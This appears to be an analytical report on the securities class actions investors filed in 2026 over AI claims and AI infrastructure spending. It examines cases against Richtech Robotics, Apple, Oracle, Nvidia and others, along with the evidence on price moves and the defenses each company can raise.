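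Suits against companies that build AI infrastructure are the hardest to classify. In January 2026, investors sued the cloud company CoreWeave, alleging that it had overstated its ability to meet demand and understated the risk of relying on one data-center supplier. The D&O Diary's *AI Infrastructure Company Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) describes the first allegation as an "AI-washing type" and the second as a concealed AI risk. CRA uses the case to illustrate allegations about demand and income, and Shikowitz and colleagues classify it under timelines. The investors do not allege that CoreWeave lied about what an AI model can do. The D&O Diary suggested that AI infrastructure companies might need their own category, because AI is their whole business, whereas most earlier defendants were companies in other industries adapting to it.

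By September, the D&O Diary was listing four kinds of allegation besides AI washing: understated AI risks, problems building infrastructure, misleading statements about AI spending, and follow-on derivative suits. The derivative suits, which are not class actions, accuse managers of exposing their companies to copyright claims by training AI on protected works.

### Which companies investors sued in 2026

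Cornerstone Research classifies suits by what the defendant does with AI, not by what it allegedly misrepresented. "AI development" covers models, algorithms and automation tools that a company makes for customers, while "AI usage" covers AI that improves an existing product. "Infrastructure or hardware" includes cloud platforms and graphics chips. "Data centers" covers the physical sites, including land purchases and power supply.

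Of the 15 AI-related suits in the first half of 2026, seven concerned AI development, including one that also concerned usage, and two concerned usage alone. Five involved data centers and four involved infrastructure or hardware, including three that involved both. None concerned self-driving vehicles, the subject of four suits from 2020 through 2025.

Data centers are the clearest change. Cornerstone Research found five data-center suits in six months, after only one in the previous six years. The wider move toward physical equipment began earlier. In 2024 at least 12 of the 15 AI-related suits concerned the development or use of AI. In 2025 no more than eight of 16 did, and six concerned infrastructure or hardware alone. Data centers and hardware together account for six of the 15 suits in early 2026, about the same share as in 2025. The change in 2026 was mostly in the kind of infrastructure,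 from chips and cloud services toward the buildings and their power supply. With so few suits, two or three filings more or fewer would change these comparisons.

A company's role in AI does not reliably predict what investors accuse it of. Two suits from June 2026 against software companies make different allegations, and neither, as described here, accuses the company of exaggerating its AI. Microsoft's investors say the company told them too little about its rapidly growing AI spending. According to the D&O Diary, ZoomInfo's investors accept that the company described its AI initiatives accurately but say it hid the threat AI posed to its long-term business.

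### How much of the 2026 total is AI washing

None of the main counts gives a separate figure for AI-washing suits in 2026. Cornerstone Research has no AI-washing category, NERA's summary does not divide its 18 suits by allegation, and CRA breaks its count down by label only for the whole period since 2021. The record that Alston & Bird announced covers suits with AI-related allegations of any kind, so it does not establish a record for AI-washing suits.

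If the earlier shares of 43% to 65% still held, roughly six to ten of Cornerstone Research's 15 suits would allege AI washing. Ten looks too high for 2026. Six of the suits concern data centers or hardware, where disputes tend to be about capacity, customers and construction. The other nine concern the development or use of AI, but some of them are probably about spending or competition, as the Microsoft and ZoomInfo suits are.

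CRA names four of the seven suits it counted in the first quarter of 2026, those against CoreWeave, Fermi, Oracle and Richtech Robotics. It describes disputes over the ability to meet demand, dependence on a single customer, the cost of infrastructure and a supposed partnership with Microsoft. CRA does not mention AI-washing allegations in these four suits, though the complaints may contain them.

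Probably about five to eight of the 15 suits involve AI washing. That range includes false claims about what companies have earned from AI, but not optimistic forecasts of demand or promises to build data centers. The D&O Diary's broader definition could support a much higher number on the same facts.

Even a precise count of AI-washing complaints would reflect only what lawyers chose to allege. Law360 describes a loop in which each prominent AI suit attracts publicity that encourages other plaintiffs to file. The same publicity could encourage lawyers to present an ordinary missed forecast as AI washing, which would raise the count even if companies were exaggerating no more than before.

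The labels also do not show how strong an accusation is. The Innodata complaint is among the clearest examples of alleged AI washing, since the investors use the term and say that the company supplied manual labor and did no AI work of its own. A judge dismissed the complaint in April 2026 but allowed the investors to refile.

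## Suits over AI capabilities that plaintiffs say were missing or exaggerated

Some AI-washing claims are far easier to check than others. If a robot maker says it is developing software with Microsoft, a reporter can ask Microsoft. If an online beauty company says AI chooses its customers' products, an outsider can't easily tell whether the company uses a trained model or a short list of rules, and some definitions of AI include both. The five suits below cover this range.

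| Company | What it allegedly overstated | What investors say was true | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richtech Robotics | Its work with Microsoft | It took part in a free program open to Microsoft customers | Ask Microsoft |
| Datavault AI | The value of its partnerships and the trading on its data platform | The partnerships were worth less and there was little trading | Read the deal terms; trading volume needs platform records |
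| Apple | The readiness of new Siri features | It had no working prototype | Wait for the features; only Apple's records show what existed at the time |
| Innodata | Its AI expertise | It supplied manual labor | Interview workers |
| Oddity Tech | The "proprietary AI" that matched customers with products | It was a rules-based questionnaire | Inspect the code |

### Richtech's two days in January

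Richtech makes service robots, including a drinks server called ADAM. In fiscal 2025 it lost nearly $16 million on revenue of about $5 million, and it needed cash. It missed the deadline for its annual report, which it filed on January 20, 2026. According to Hunterbrook Media's *Microsoft Denies Partnership with Richtech Robotics*, the delay should have barred the company from using its usual, streamlined process for selling new shares until at least January 2027.

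At 8:00 a.m. Eastern time on January 27, Richtech Robotics (2026) announced "a hands-on collaboration with Microsoft" to develop AI for its robots, and described it in a subheading as a "joint engineering effort". The shares were up 14.7% before the market opened, according to Tiger Newspress' *Richtech Robotics Collaborates with Microsoft to Advance Agentic AI*. They closed up 44.6%, which added more than $370 million to the company's market value.

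On the same day, Richtech agreed to sell 8.5 million new shares to an institutional investor for $38.7 million. It announced the sale at 8:00 a.m. on Wednesday. Richtech's stock fell sharply that morning, according to Benzinga's *Richtech Robotics Stock Slides On $38.7 Million Offering* (2026).

Hunterbrook published its article at noon on Thursday. A Microsoft representative had told the outlet that Richtech took part in "a standard customer engagement" with "no commercial element". Hunterbrook concluded that this was a free, week-long program open to any customer who wanted to use Microsoft's AI tools. By 1:27 p.m., *Microsoft Reportedly Denies AI Co-Innovation Lab Partnership With Richtech Robotics* (Suresh, 2026) had relayed the story to readers of Stocktwits, a social network for traders. Richtech completed its share sale the same day.

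An investor sued in federal court in Nevada on Monday, February 2, two trading days after the article. The Rosen Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) proposes a class of everyone who bought Richtech securities between January 27 and noon on January 29. That period included about 15.5 hours of regular trading.

| Date | Closing price | Change | Main news |
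|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, January 26 | $3.81 | – | – |
| Tuesday, January 27 | $5.51 | +45% | Microsoft announcement |
| Wednesday, January 28 | $5.08 | −8% | Share sale |
| Thursday, January 29 | $4.02 | −21% | Hunterbrook's article |
| Friday, January 30 | $3.58 | −11% | – |

The complaint gives the closing prices for Monday, Tuesday and Thursday. Wednesday's can be calculated from the complaint's figure for Thursday's fall, and Friday's comes from the law firm DiCello Levitt.

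### What the price moves can prove

Richtech made a claim and its share price rose $1.70, then Microsoft contradicted the claim and the price fell $1.06. Few securities cases offer investors such a clear sequence. In a typical suit with a year-long class period, hundreds of events could have moved the price.

Even so, the article can't explain the whole loss. Someone who bought at Tuesday's close and sold at Thursday's lost $1.49 a share, but 43 cents of that came on Wednesday, before Hunterbrook had published anything. The share sale is the most obvious possible cause, but dilution explains little of the fall. Judging by the jump in its market value, Richtech had roughly 218 million shares, so selling another 8.5 million at a discount should have cost existing holders about 4 cents a share. Traders may also have taken the sale as a sign that the price was too high, or Tuesday's excitement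 may have been fading.

By Friday the shares were 23 cents below Monday's close. If the Microsoft announcement alone had distorted the price, they should have settled near $3.81. Some of the extra fall may reflect a loss of trust in Richtech's managers, or the article's coverage of the late annual report, the company's losses and earlier accusations of fraud. Investors can argue that the deception caused the distrust. But a loss caused by distrust is different from the loss from overpaying on Tuesday, and an economist would have to separate the two.

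Richtech has a more basic defense. The investors mainly allege that it had no commercial relationship with Microsoft, but its annual report had disclosed a "non-commercial technology collaboration" with Microsoft a week before the announcement. Richtech pointed to the report when Hunterbrook asked for comment. In an efficient market, the share price would already have reflected that disclosure when the investors bought.

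Although the annual report weakens the claim that Richtech hid the truth, it strengthens the claim that its executives knew it. The report suggests that Richtech knew the arrangement was non-commercial, and the company then left that word out of an announcement that sent its shares up 45%. Hunterbrook asked why and got no reply. Readers also couldn't have learned from the phrase in the annual report that the program was free and open to any customer.

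In the passages of the announcement that the complaint quotes, Richtech described a "collaboration" and engineers who "worked together", but did not mention a partnership. The word "partnership" came from news headlines, including Hunterbrook's. Microsoft confirmed that the engagement took place and disputed only its importance. A court may have to decide whether "joint engineering effort" fairly describes a week in a customer program, which is a narrower question than whether Richtech made up the relationship.

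### Who gained from the share sale

The investors allege that Richtech made the claim to raise the price of the shares it was about to sell. They allege this "upon information and belief", so they need facts to support it.

Hunterbrook did not know when Richtech had signed the deal. It wrote that Richtech could have charged an inflated price if it signed after the surge, but that the institutional investor would have got cheap shares just before the surge if Richtech signed before the announcement. Richtech Robotics' *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on February 17, gives the signing date as January 27, the day of the surge, and the price as $4.55.

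That price was 74 cents above Monday's close, or about $6.3 million over the whole sale, so Richtech probably benefited from the surge. The institutional investor seems to have done worse. Its shares were worth $4.02 each on the day the sale closed, and $2.76 on the day Richtech asked regulators to let the investor resell them publicly. By then, unless it had hedged, the investor was down 39% from what it paid.

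The D&O Diary (2026) called the suit a "classic example of alleged AI-washing" to the extent that Richtech overstated the relationship. It also noted that two other price-manipulation suits, unrelated to AI, were filed within days of this one. All of these accusations remain unproven.

The case has since grown to include more serious accusations than the original one. According to Hagens Berman, co-lead counsel for the investors, an amended complaint alleges that Richtech imported robots from China and put its own label on them. It also alleges that the robots followed "fixed, preprogrammed waypoints" and lacked the AI that the company claimed, and that a relationship with the chip maker NVIDIA amounted to buying hardware and belonging to a public program.

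The amended complaint adds a second corrective disclosure. On June 12, 2026, Richtech announced that investors should no longer rely on its accounts for fiscal 2024 and 2025, or on several sets of quarterly figures. It also said that an accounting weakness it had described as fixed was not. The investors argue that sales figures were the only objective measure of the robots' commercial success. That is a reasonable point about sales, but a company can keep bad accounts and still make robots that use AI. The June announcement also makes the price evidence harder to interpret, because investors who sold on the news may have been reacting to the accounts alone.

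Hagens Berman lists the case as active before Judge Richard Boulware in Nevada.

### When the evidence comes from a short seller

Hunterbrook Media has an affiliated investment fund, Hunterbrook Capital, that can trade on its reporting. When the article appeared, the fund had bet against Richtech and bought shares in a group of comparable companies, so it would profit if Richtech did worse than its peers, even if the whole sector rose.

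The first Richtech complaint relies heavily on this one article, describing or quoting it for eight consecutive paragraphs in the part about how the truth came out. The complaint therefore can't count as independent confirmation of it. The D&O Diary advises caution about suits based solely on short sellers' reports.

It is best to weigh each claim in a report like Hunterbrook's separately. Microsoft's statement is strong evidence because it came from a named company with no obvious interest in a lower Richtech share price, and because Richtech responded by pointing to its own similar description. The suggestion that Richtech planned a "pump" is weaker because Hunterbrook inferred it from the timing. Hunterbrook's financial interest is a good reason to discount that inference, but it hardly affects the reliability of Microsoft's quoted statement.

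Four months earlier, in September 2025, Capybara Research's *Richtech Robotics* had been harsher, calling the company a "China Hustle" that sold rebranded Chinese robots and predicting criminal investigations. Capybara says its affiliates' trading profits fund its work. Richtech did not respond publicly, according to Hunterbrook. The amended complaint now makes a similar accusation about rebranded robots. This would add a lot to Capybara's account if the lawyers got it from import records or former employees, but nothing if they took it from Capybara's report.

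The suit against Datavault AI is the other one in this section that began with a short seller. The company, called WiSA Technologies until February 2025, announced a $210 million deal in September 2024 for the intellectual property of Data Vault Holdings, including a platform for trading data recorded on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. According to Levine, investors dispute the value of three deals the company announced in 2025: a partnership with Burke Products, a "$150 million strategic investment" from Scilex, and a technology license to Nature's Miracle for a $2 million fee.

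On October 31, 2025, the short seller Wolfpack Research published a report on Datavault, and the shares fell 19.44% to $2.03. The first suit came nine months later, in August 2026, and its class period covers the almost 14 months ending the day before the report. Datavault has told shareholders that the claims are without merit and that it will defend itself. The judge in Pennsylvania has not yet chosen a lead plaintiff, so the case is at a much earlier stage than Richtech's.

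The Scilex case may not be an AI-washing case, but it is a useful comparison with Richtech because both companies named their partners. When a company names its partner, outsiders can check that the deal exists, but not necessarily what it is worth. Scilex's investment has a stated amount that they can compare with what changed hands, while the business value of a partnership is largely a matter of opinion.

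The investors also allege that Datavault's 2024 announcement of its new chief executive, Nathaniel Bradley, left out earlier SEC charges against him, which they say he settled. SEC charges are usually public, so the investors shouldn't need to rely on a short seller to show that they exist. But as with Richtech's annual report, this also creates a problem for them. If anyone could have looked up the charges in 2024, Datavault can argue that the market already knew about them and that reading about them again in 2025 didn't cause the fall.

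The 19% fall shows that traders took Wolfpack's report seriously, but shares can fall just as far on a false report. The second Datavault suit, filed in September 2026, relies less on Wolfpack because it adds price falls in May and August 2026, including one after the company published its quarterly results. A company has no reason to make its results look worse than they are, so those falls are better evidence of a problem with the business, though they don't necessarily show that anyone lied about it.

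### Apple's promise of a better Siri

Apple itself announced that its new Siri would be late. At its developer conference in June 2024, the company had previewed two upgrades to the voice assistant, one that would let it draw on a user's personal information and another that would let it respond to what was on the screen. Apple planned to include them in that year's iPhone software and promoted them when it launched the iPhone 16. They were still unfinished in February 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026).

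According to Shah and colleagues, investors allege that Apple had no functional prototype and no reasonable basis for believing it could deliver what it advertised. The original suit, filed in California in 2025, covered the year ending June 9, 2025, the day Apple presented its next round of software with only modest changes to its AI. GigaLaw's *Shareholders Sue Apple for Overstating Progress on AI Features* put the potential losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

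The first corrective disclosure was Apple's announcement in March 2025 that it was delaying some of the upgrades. Kessler Topaz, a law firm that represents investors, says the news made the shares fall sharply. It also points to April 30 and May 1, when Apple gave no specific date for the new Siri. But on those two days a judge also found that Apple had willfully violated a court order in its dispute with the game maker Epic over App Store rules, and chief executive Tim Cook acknowledged the dispute was a risk to the company.

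The investors are suing over Epic as well as Siri, so for now they don't have to choose between the two explanations for the fall in Apple's share price. If the judge dismissed the Epic claims and kept the Siri claims, the investors would have to work out how much of the fall in those two days came from Siri. It might be very little, because the ruling was new and Apple's failure to name a date was hardly a surprise after the March delay.

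Apple moved to dismiss the suit on February 25, 2026, arguing that there was no proof it knew in June 2024 that the two features would take longer than expected, according to Channel Africa's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction*. Both sides have since finished their written arguments, according to Kessler Topaz, so the judge's ruling is next.

The Siri claims center on whether Apple had a working prototype of the features in June 2024. Only Apple's engineers and their records can settle that question, and discovery hasn't opened yet. The features didn't arrive on time, but software is often late, and a missed deadline doesn't show that the company expected to miss it.

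Even proof that there was no prototype might not be enough, because Apple could have shown a mock-up and honestly believed that its engineers would build the feature within months. Evidence that engineers had warned executives that the schedule was impossible would make the investors' case much stronger. But many people who watch a company preview a feature will assume that some version of it works, and a delay of more than a year and a half makes the original schedule look careless at best.

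By late July 2026, a judge had approved a $250 million settlement that pays iPhone buyers up to $95 per device over the same features, according to Miller (2026), in *Apple's $250 million Siri settlement just got approved, here's who gets paid*. The settlement is only limited evidence of how the investors will do. The buyers complained that their phones lacked advertised features, but the investors must also prove scienter and loss causation.

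### When the dispute is about the word "AI"

Innodata's investors dispute the company's description of its whole business. In a complaint quoted by CRA, they allege that it actually supplied "brut labor to companies working in AI".

Much of this depends on what counts as AI work. Developers of AI models need people to label images, sort text and grade answers, so a company that organizes this labor can fairly be called part of the AI industry. If Innodata said only that it helped customers build AI, the statement could be true even if people did all the work by hand, but former employees could contradict a claim that its own software did the work. Investors who dispute claims of full automation, as in the suits against Upstart and General Motors, can likewise draw on accounts from people who did the supposedly automated work.

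A software company can often serve another customer at little extra cost, while a company that sells labor has to hire more people. Investors who thought they were buying a software company but got a labor business would have overpaid for the shares even if every reported sale was genuine.

The investors' allegation that Innodata did no AI at all is hard to prove, though, because the company could rebut it with a single working model of its own. A narrower allegation, such as that people did most of the work on a named product, would be less dramatic but harder to rebut.

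The class period also makes the case difficult. It runs nearly five years, from May 2019 to February 2024, whereas Richtech's original period lasted about two days. A reputation for AI expertise probably raised a share price much less in 2019 than in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI fashionable. The same exaggeration could have inflated the shares by different amounts in different years, and the investors would need a method for estimating each amount. They would also have to show what executives knew when they made each statement. The April 2026 dismissal came about a year after the investors' second amended complaint and left them free to refile.

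Claims that are easier to check may lead to shorter class periods. In these five cases, the easiest claim to check has the shortest period and one of the vaguest has the longest. Hunterbrook needed only an answer from Microsoft to challenge Richtech's announcement, while a general claim of expertise can go unchallenged for years. But five cases can't establish a pattern, especially since lawyers choose the dates and a longer period brings more buyers into the class.

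The Oddity Tech case may be the hardest of the five to judge from outside. The company sells beauty products online and told investors that it used "proprietary AI" to match customers with products. In a 2024 suit, investors allege that the matching engine was a basic rules-based questionnaire, according to Shah and colleagues.

Such a questionnaire could simply ask about a customer's skin type and coloring, then look up the recommended product in a table. If Oddity's own staff wrote the table, "proprietary" would be literally true of the software, and "AI" might be too under the broader definitions, even though most investors in 2024 would not have recognized it as AI.

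Customers couldn't tell from using the website whether the engine used AI, because a trained model and a good lookup table might recommend the same product. The investors would do better to find a more specific claim, such as a statement by executives that the engine learned from customers' purchases. If the table never changed, that statement would be false under any definition of AI.

Oddity could also argue that the method made no difference to its business, because the sales were real whether AI or a questionnaire produced them. The investors would then need to show that the AI itself raised the share price, perhaps because a learning system would keep improving or be harder for competitors to copy. A fall in the share price would support them only if the news that caused it was about the technology and not about disappointing sales.

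## Suits over AI demand, spending and data centres

Oracle is building data centers for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Investors are suing Oracle over what it told them about the cost, how soon the spending would pay off and how much depended on one customer. Other investors have brought similar suits against companies that supply power and cooling for data centers, and against an advertising company over how quickly its customers were moving to a new AI product.

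### Why forecasts are hard to prove false

A claim that software works without human help is true or false when an executive makes it, but a forecast can turn out wrong even if the executive believed it. If a chief executive predicts 40% growth and the company grows 20%, investors generally have to show that she did not believe the forecast, or that it was misleading because she left out a fact. The 1995 Act also protects many forecasts that come with adequate warnings.

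Statements about spending plans can be even harder to challenge. In June 2025 Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, told analysts that capital expenditure (spending on equipment and other long-lived assets) would be "over $25 billion" in the fiscal year ending in May 2026. By December the forecast was $50 billion. That is still "over $25 billion", and Catz had said on the same call that the figure "may turn out to be understated". Investors can fairly complain that few listeners would have expected it to double, but that doesn't make her statement false.

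Forecasts about AI infrastructure also depend heavily on other companies. Oracle could finish every data centre on time and still miss its revenue targets if OpenAI ran short of money, so a missed target is weak evidence of what Oracle's executives knew when they set it.

Investors therefore have a stronger case when they can point to a statement about the present within a forecast. Catz also told analysts that "We don't build unless we've got orders", which could be checked against Oracle's own records. A warning can also misstate the present, as when a company says it "may" borrow more after it has already decided to do so.

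### Oracle's shareholders

The shareholder suit began in federal court in Delaware on February 3, 2026. The original complaint, *Barrows v. Oracle* (2026), covers June 12 to December 16, 2025. During that time, executives told investors that spending on data centers would quickly produce revenue. In September, Catz announced that Oracle's backlog, meaning contracted revenue it had not yet earned, had risen 359% to $455 billion.

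The shareholders say Oracle's spending was going to grow far faster than its near-term revenue, putting its credit rating, cash flow and ability to pay for its projects at risk. They list five days on which they say the truth came out.

| Date in 2025 | News | Closing price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 24 | The rating agency S&P warned that OpenAI could provide over a third of revenue by fiscal 2028 | $308.46 | −1.7% |
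| September 25 | Analysts at Rothschild & Co Redburn rated the shares "Sell" | $291.33 | −5.6% |
| December 11 | Weak quarterly results and the $50 billion spending forecast | $198.85 | −10.8% |
| December 12 | $248 billion of future leases, and a report of delayed data centers | $189.97 | −4.5% |
| December 17 | A report that the investment firm Blue Owl would not fund a $10 billion data center | $178.46 | −5.4% |

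From September 23 to December 17 the shares lost $135.37, but these five days account for only $65.73 of that. Almost all of the rest, $68.32, came between September 25 and December 10, a period in which the complaint identifies no disclosure. Traders may have been slowly absorbing the September warnings or losing enthusiasm for AI shares in general. The shareholders will find it hard to recover that half of the loss without tying it to specific news.

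The five disclosures also differ in quality. Rothschild's analysts gave their opinion that the market was overestimating Oracle's growth. If they based it on public information, Oracle can argue that an efficient market already had the facts and that the report revealed no fraud. The lease figure was new. Oracle had reported just under $100 billion of such commitments a quarter earlier, and analysts at the research firm CreditSights called the increase a "bombshell disclosure". But Oracle can't have hidden leases in September that it only agreed to in October or November, so the shareholders need to know when it negotiated them.

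The complaint contains some evidence that helps Oracle, because it cites two warnings that anyone who bought shares in August could have read. In July 2025 the rating agencies S&P and Moody's both lowered their outlook for the company to "negative". S&P expected weak cash flow for at least two years, and Moody's said that no other large cloud company was entering the AI buildout with as much debt relative to its size.

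Two European fund managers, SEB Funds and Sparinvest, now lead the case. Their amended complaint of July 14, 2026 runs to 105 pages, compared with 26 for the original, and drops one of the six executives as a defendant. According to Kessler Topaz's case summary, *Oracle Corporation*, the new complaint also alleges that executives falsely claimed Oracle could pay for its expansion with the money it had available. That statement is easier to challenge than a growth forecast because it concerns Oracle's finances at the time.

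The amended complaint also seems to give a different reason for the price fall on September 24. The original complaint attributed the fall to S&P's warning about OpenAI, but according to Kessler Topaz's summary, the market learned that day that Oracle was selling $18 billion of bonds, some with 40-year maturities. Both pieces of news may have mattered, but because the price fell less than 2%, an economist would struggle to say how much each contributed, or whether either did.

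The shareholders could point to executives' stock sales as evidence that the executives knew of the problems. InvestmentNews' *Investors sue Oracle, allege executives dumped $1.87B amid AI hype* (2026) reports such an allegation. But executives at a company of Oracle's size hold a lot of stock and sell it for many reasons. The sales would be much stronger evidence if they were unusually large or well timed compared with the same executives' past sales.

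The D&O Diary's *Oracle hit with massive AI infrastructure related securities suit* (2026) argued that the suit "reads more like a mismanagement case than a misrepresentation case" and was premature, since nobody yet knew whether the investments would pay off. That was still unclear in early December 2026. Oracle's backlog had grown to $664 billion, but its shares had fallen to about $107, and free cash flow was still negative in the latest quarter. The success or failure of the buildout would not establish whether anyone lied in 2025.

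The court gave Oracle until September 16 to move to dismiss the amended complaint and until December 18 to file its final written argument, so a ruling is unlikely before 2027.

### Oracle's bondholders

Oracle bondholders have brought separate suits, one of which has survived a motion to dismiss. In September 2025 Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds. The offering document, dated September 24, warned that the company "may incur additional indebtedness in the future". On January 14, 2026 the Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan and other bondholders sued in New York state court, alleging that Oracle was already planning to borrow more and had hidden how heavily it depended on OpenAI.

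According to *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* (Ehsan, 2026), Oracle signed a five-year, $300 billion contract with OpenAI about two weeks before it sold the notes. About seven weeks after the sale, it obtained $38 billion of loans for data centers in Texas and Wisconsin that serve the contract. Companies rarely arrange loans of that size in a few days, so the bondholders' theory that a plan existed in September is plausible. Oracle's planning documents and its correspondence with the banks should show how far the talks had gone.

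The notes then lost value. The bondholders called the market's reaction to the new debt "swift and bracing" and said the notes began trading at yields comparable to those of lower-rated companies, according to Insurance Journal's *Oracle Sued by Bondholders Over Losses Tied to AI Buildout* (2026). Oracle declined to comment when the suit was filed.

On December 2, 2026, Justice Andrew Borrok refused to dismiss the bondholders' case. The bondholders allege that OpenAI accounted for about $300 billion, or two-thirds, of Oracle's $455.3 billion backlog, whereas Oracle had attributed the increase to "certain significant cloud contracts". According to an account of the decision that Ehsan cites, the judge wrote that Oracle "could not speak a half-truth" about the backlog. He did not decide whether the bondholders' allegations are true.

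The ruling is only weak evidence about how the shareholders will fare in Delaware, because they must prove scienter, while the bondholders are suing under the 1933 Act and need not prove an intent to mislead. But the New York case can now move into discovery, which could reveal how much of Oracle's backlog comes from OpenAI, a figure that Oracle has never disclosed and the shareholders would also like to know.

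Both cases involve Oracle's $18 billion bond sale. Shareholders say the sale helped reveal how badly Oracle needed money, while bondholders say the offering documents hid how much more it would need. Both claims could be true, because investors could see from the sale that Oracle was borrowing heavily without knowing that another $38 billion of debt was coming.

A pension fund for police and firefighters in Sterling Heights, Michigan, filed a second bondholder suit in Tennessee state court on July 1, 2026, over $25 billion of notes that Oracle had sold in February. The Next Web's *Investors sue Oracle, say it hid how shaky the OpenAI deal was* (2026) reports the fund's claim that Oracle knew OpenAI had missed its revenue and user targets. The fund also says OpenAI's finance chief had privately doubted whether the company could pay for all the computing it had agreed to buy.

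If those claims are true, they concern facts that existed when Oracle sold the notes, so the parties would not need to argue about forecasts. The weak point may be Oracle's access to the information, because OpenAI is a private company and its finance chief could have had doubts without sharing them with a supplier. The fund does not have to prove intent, but it must show that the offering documents were wrong or incomplete. Oracle declined to comment on this suit too.

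Cornerstone Research's count of AI-related suits covers only federal cases, so neither bondholder suit is in its total for 2026.

### Microsoft's two suits

Investors sued Microsoft in June 2026 over its AI spending and again in August over its AI strategy. The August suit was filed in federal court in Washington state. According to Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*, the plaintiffs say Microsoft's leaders praised its AI products and its multibillion-dollar partnership with OpenAI while the company broke copyright law to train its models and fell behind other AI developers.

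The second accusation, about falling behind, resembles the forecast cases. Customers and researchers constantly compare AI models in public, so Microsoft can argue that investors could see how its products ranked. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case with private information, such as usage figures that contradicted what executives said about customer adoption.

To base a securities fraud claim on the copyright accusation, the plaintiffs have to identify a statement that the alleged violation made misleading, such as an assurance that Microsoft had the rights to its training data. Staying silent about breaking a law is not by itself securities fraud. The plaintiffs also have to connect their losses to news about copyright, so a fall in the share price caused by disappointing cloud sales would not support this part of the case.

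Law360 calls the case a "stock-drop suit", the usual nickname for a class action that follows a fall in the share price. A class action filed in August would typically only now be getting a lead plaintiff and an amended complaint.

### What the Nvidia suit is about

Nvidia sells most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The complaint filed against it in November 2026 concerns one customer, US export controls and a relationship that the chief executive, Jensen Huang, had not disclosed, rather than demand for AI.

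The Nvidia suit concerns its customer Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed had helped China obtain Nvidia chips in violation of export controls. On October 9, 2025, Nvidia said it had found "no evidence of diversion" and described its dealings with Megaspeed as normal. According to Levine (2026), in *Nvidia Securities Class Action (NVDA)*, the suit alleges that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had personal relationships with a Megaspeed executive and, separately, with Nvidia employees who reported to him, and that Nvidia told investors about neither. The plaintiff says this created risks to Nvidia's business and reputation.

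That summary includes no allegation that Nvidia exaggerated what its chips can do or how many it sells. A classifier could still count the case as AI-related because Nvidia makes AI hardware and Megaspeed runs AI data centers, but the case would be little evidence of whether companies are overstating their AI.

News reports about the relationship began on November 6, and on November 8 Nvidia's board said it had opened an independent investigation. The shares fell 4.3% on November 9 and 5.5% on November 10. On November 12 the company disclosed that Huang had resigned, and the shares fell another 4.3%, to $166.19.

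Those three falls total $25.29 a share, but the net loss over the same days was only $20.45, which implies that the shares recovered $4.84 on November 11. If investors sold on November 12 because they had lost a chief executive they admired, that day's fall reflected Huang's value to Nvidia, not the effect of an earlier lie. The plaintiff will answer that he resigned because of the conduct that Nvidia concealed. Huang's return may help economists separate the two effects, if they can isolate the market's reaction to it.

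Investor Mark Kistenmacher filed the first complaint against Nvidia and its CEO on November 9, 2026, in federal court in California. *Nvidia, CEO face shareholder class action over alleged investor deception* (Dino, 2026) reports that it covered purchases from October 9, 2025 to November 8, 2026. An amended complaint four days later extended the period to run from December 19, 2024 to November 12, 2026. The new period includes far more buyers, but those who bought in the first half of 2025 couldn't have relied on the October 9, 2025 statement, so the plaintiff needs earlier misleading statements to support their claims.

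Nvidia's best defense may be that its statements were literally true. It said it had found no evidence of diversion, and Dino reports that Nvidia's compliance team had reviewed Megaspeed's activities and found nothing illegal. The complaint quotes a report that the authorities in Singapore found insufficient evidence that the Megaspeed executive had committed an offense. The plaintiff has to argue that an assurance about Megaspeed was misleading because it omitted that Nvidia's chief executive was involved with someone who worked there. This argument is reasonable because many investors would have trusted the assurance less had they known.

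Huang has acknowledged an affair and apologized. According to President Trump, Huang said he had not known that the woman might have connections to espionage. The board reinstated him on November 23, but that did not end the congressional investigations (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). The board also created a committee on national security and export controls and began looking for a compliance chief who would report to it and not to Huang, according to Hagens Berman's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) Securities Class Action* (2026), a page for potential clients.

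The complaint relies largely on press reports, and discovery is still far off, so public findings from the investigations could become the plaintiff's best new evidence. Investors have until January 8, 2027 to apply to be lead plaintiff. As of mid-November, Nvidia had not responded in court.

In an older suit against Nvidia, investors who bought shares between August 2017 and November 2018 say the company hid how much of the demand for its chips came from cryptocurrency miners. *In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' lawyers, BLB&G, says that they asked the court on November 24, 2026 to give preliminary approval to a $290 million settlement. The case has little to do with AI, but it shows how investors can base a suit about demand on past facts, such as who bought a company's chips, rather than on forecasts.

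### Smaller companies with one big customer

Fermi develops sites with their own power supply for AI data centers. Its investors sued in January 2026, alleging that it had overstated demand and failed to disclose its reliance on a single customer. The class period runs from Fermi's initial public offering in October 2025 to December 11. The next day Fermi disclosed that its first prospective tenant had ended an agreement to help pay for construction, and the shares lost about a third of their value.

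To show that Fermi misdescribed demand in October, the investors need more than the loss of a tenant in December. They need evidence that the tenant was already wavering when Fermi described strong interest, or that Fermi had no other serious prospects at the time. The complaint has an advantage over most AI-related suits because it adds a claim under Section 11, which does not require investors who can trace their shares to the offering to prove what Fermi's executives knew. Of the seven AI-related suits that CRA counted in the first quarter of 2026, only Fermi's includes such a claim.

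Fermi's shares dropped another 18% on April 20, 2026. CRA notes that the company had just disclosed the departures of its chief executive and finance chief, and that a short seller published a report the same day. The original complaint can't rely on this drop because it was filed more than three months earlier. If an amended complaint adds the drop, the investors will have to separate the effects of the two departures and the short seller's report on the share price.

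The suit against Innventure also concerns one large customer. On November 17, 2025, its subsidiary Accelsius, which makes liquid cooling systems for chips, announced that DarkNX would use its technology across a new 300-megawatt AI data center campus in Ontario. The first phase was to consist of two 65-megawatt facilities in 2026 and 2027. In March 2026 Innventure predicted that Accelsius would be generating cash by the end of the year, and on March 30 it told investors that the DarkNX agreement was "proceeding as expected", according to Levine's account of the complaint.

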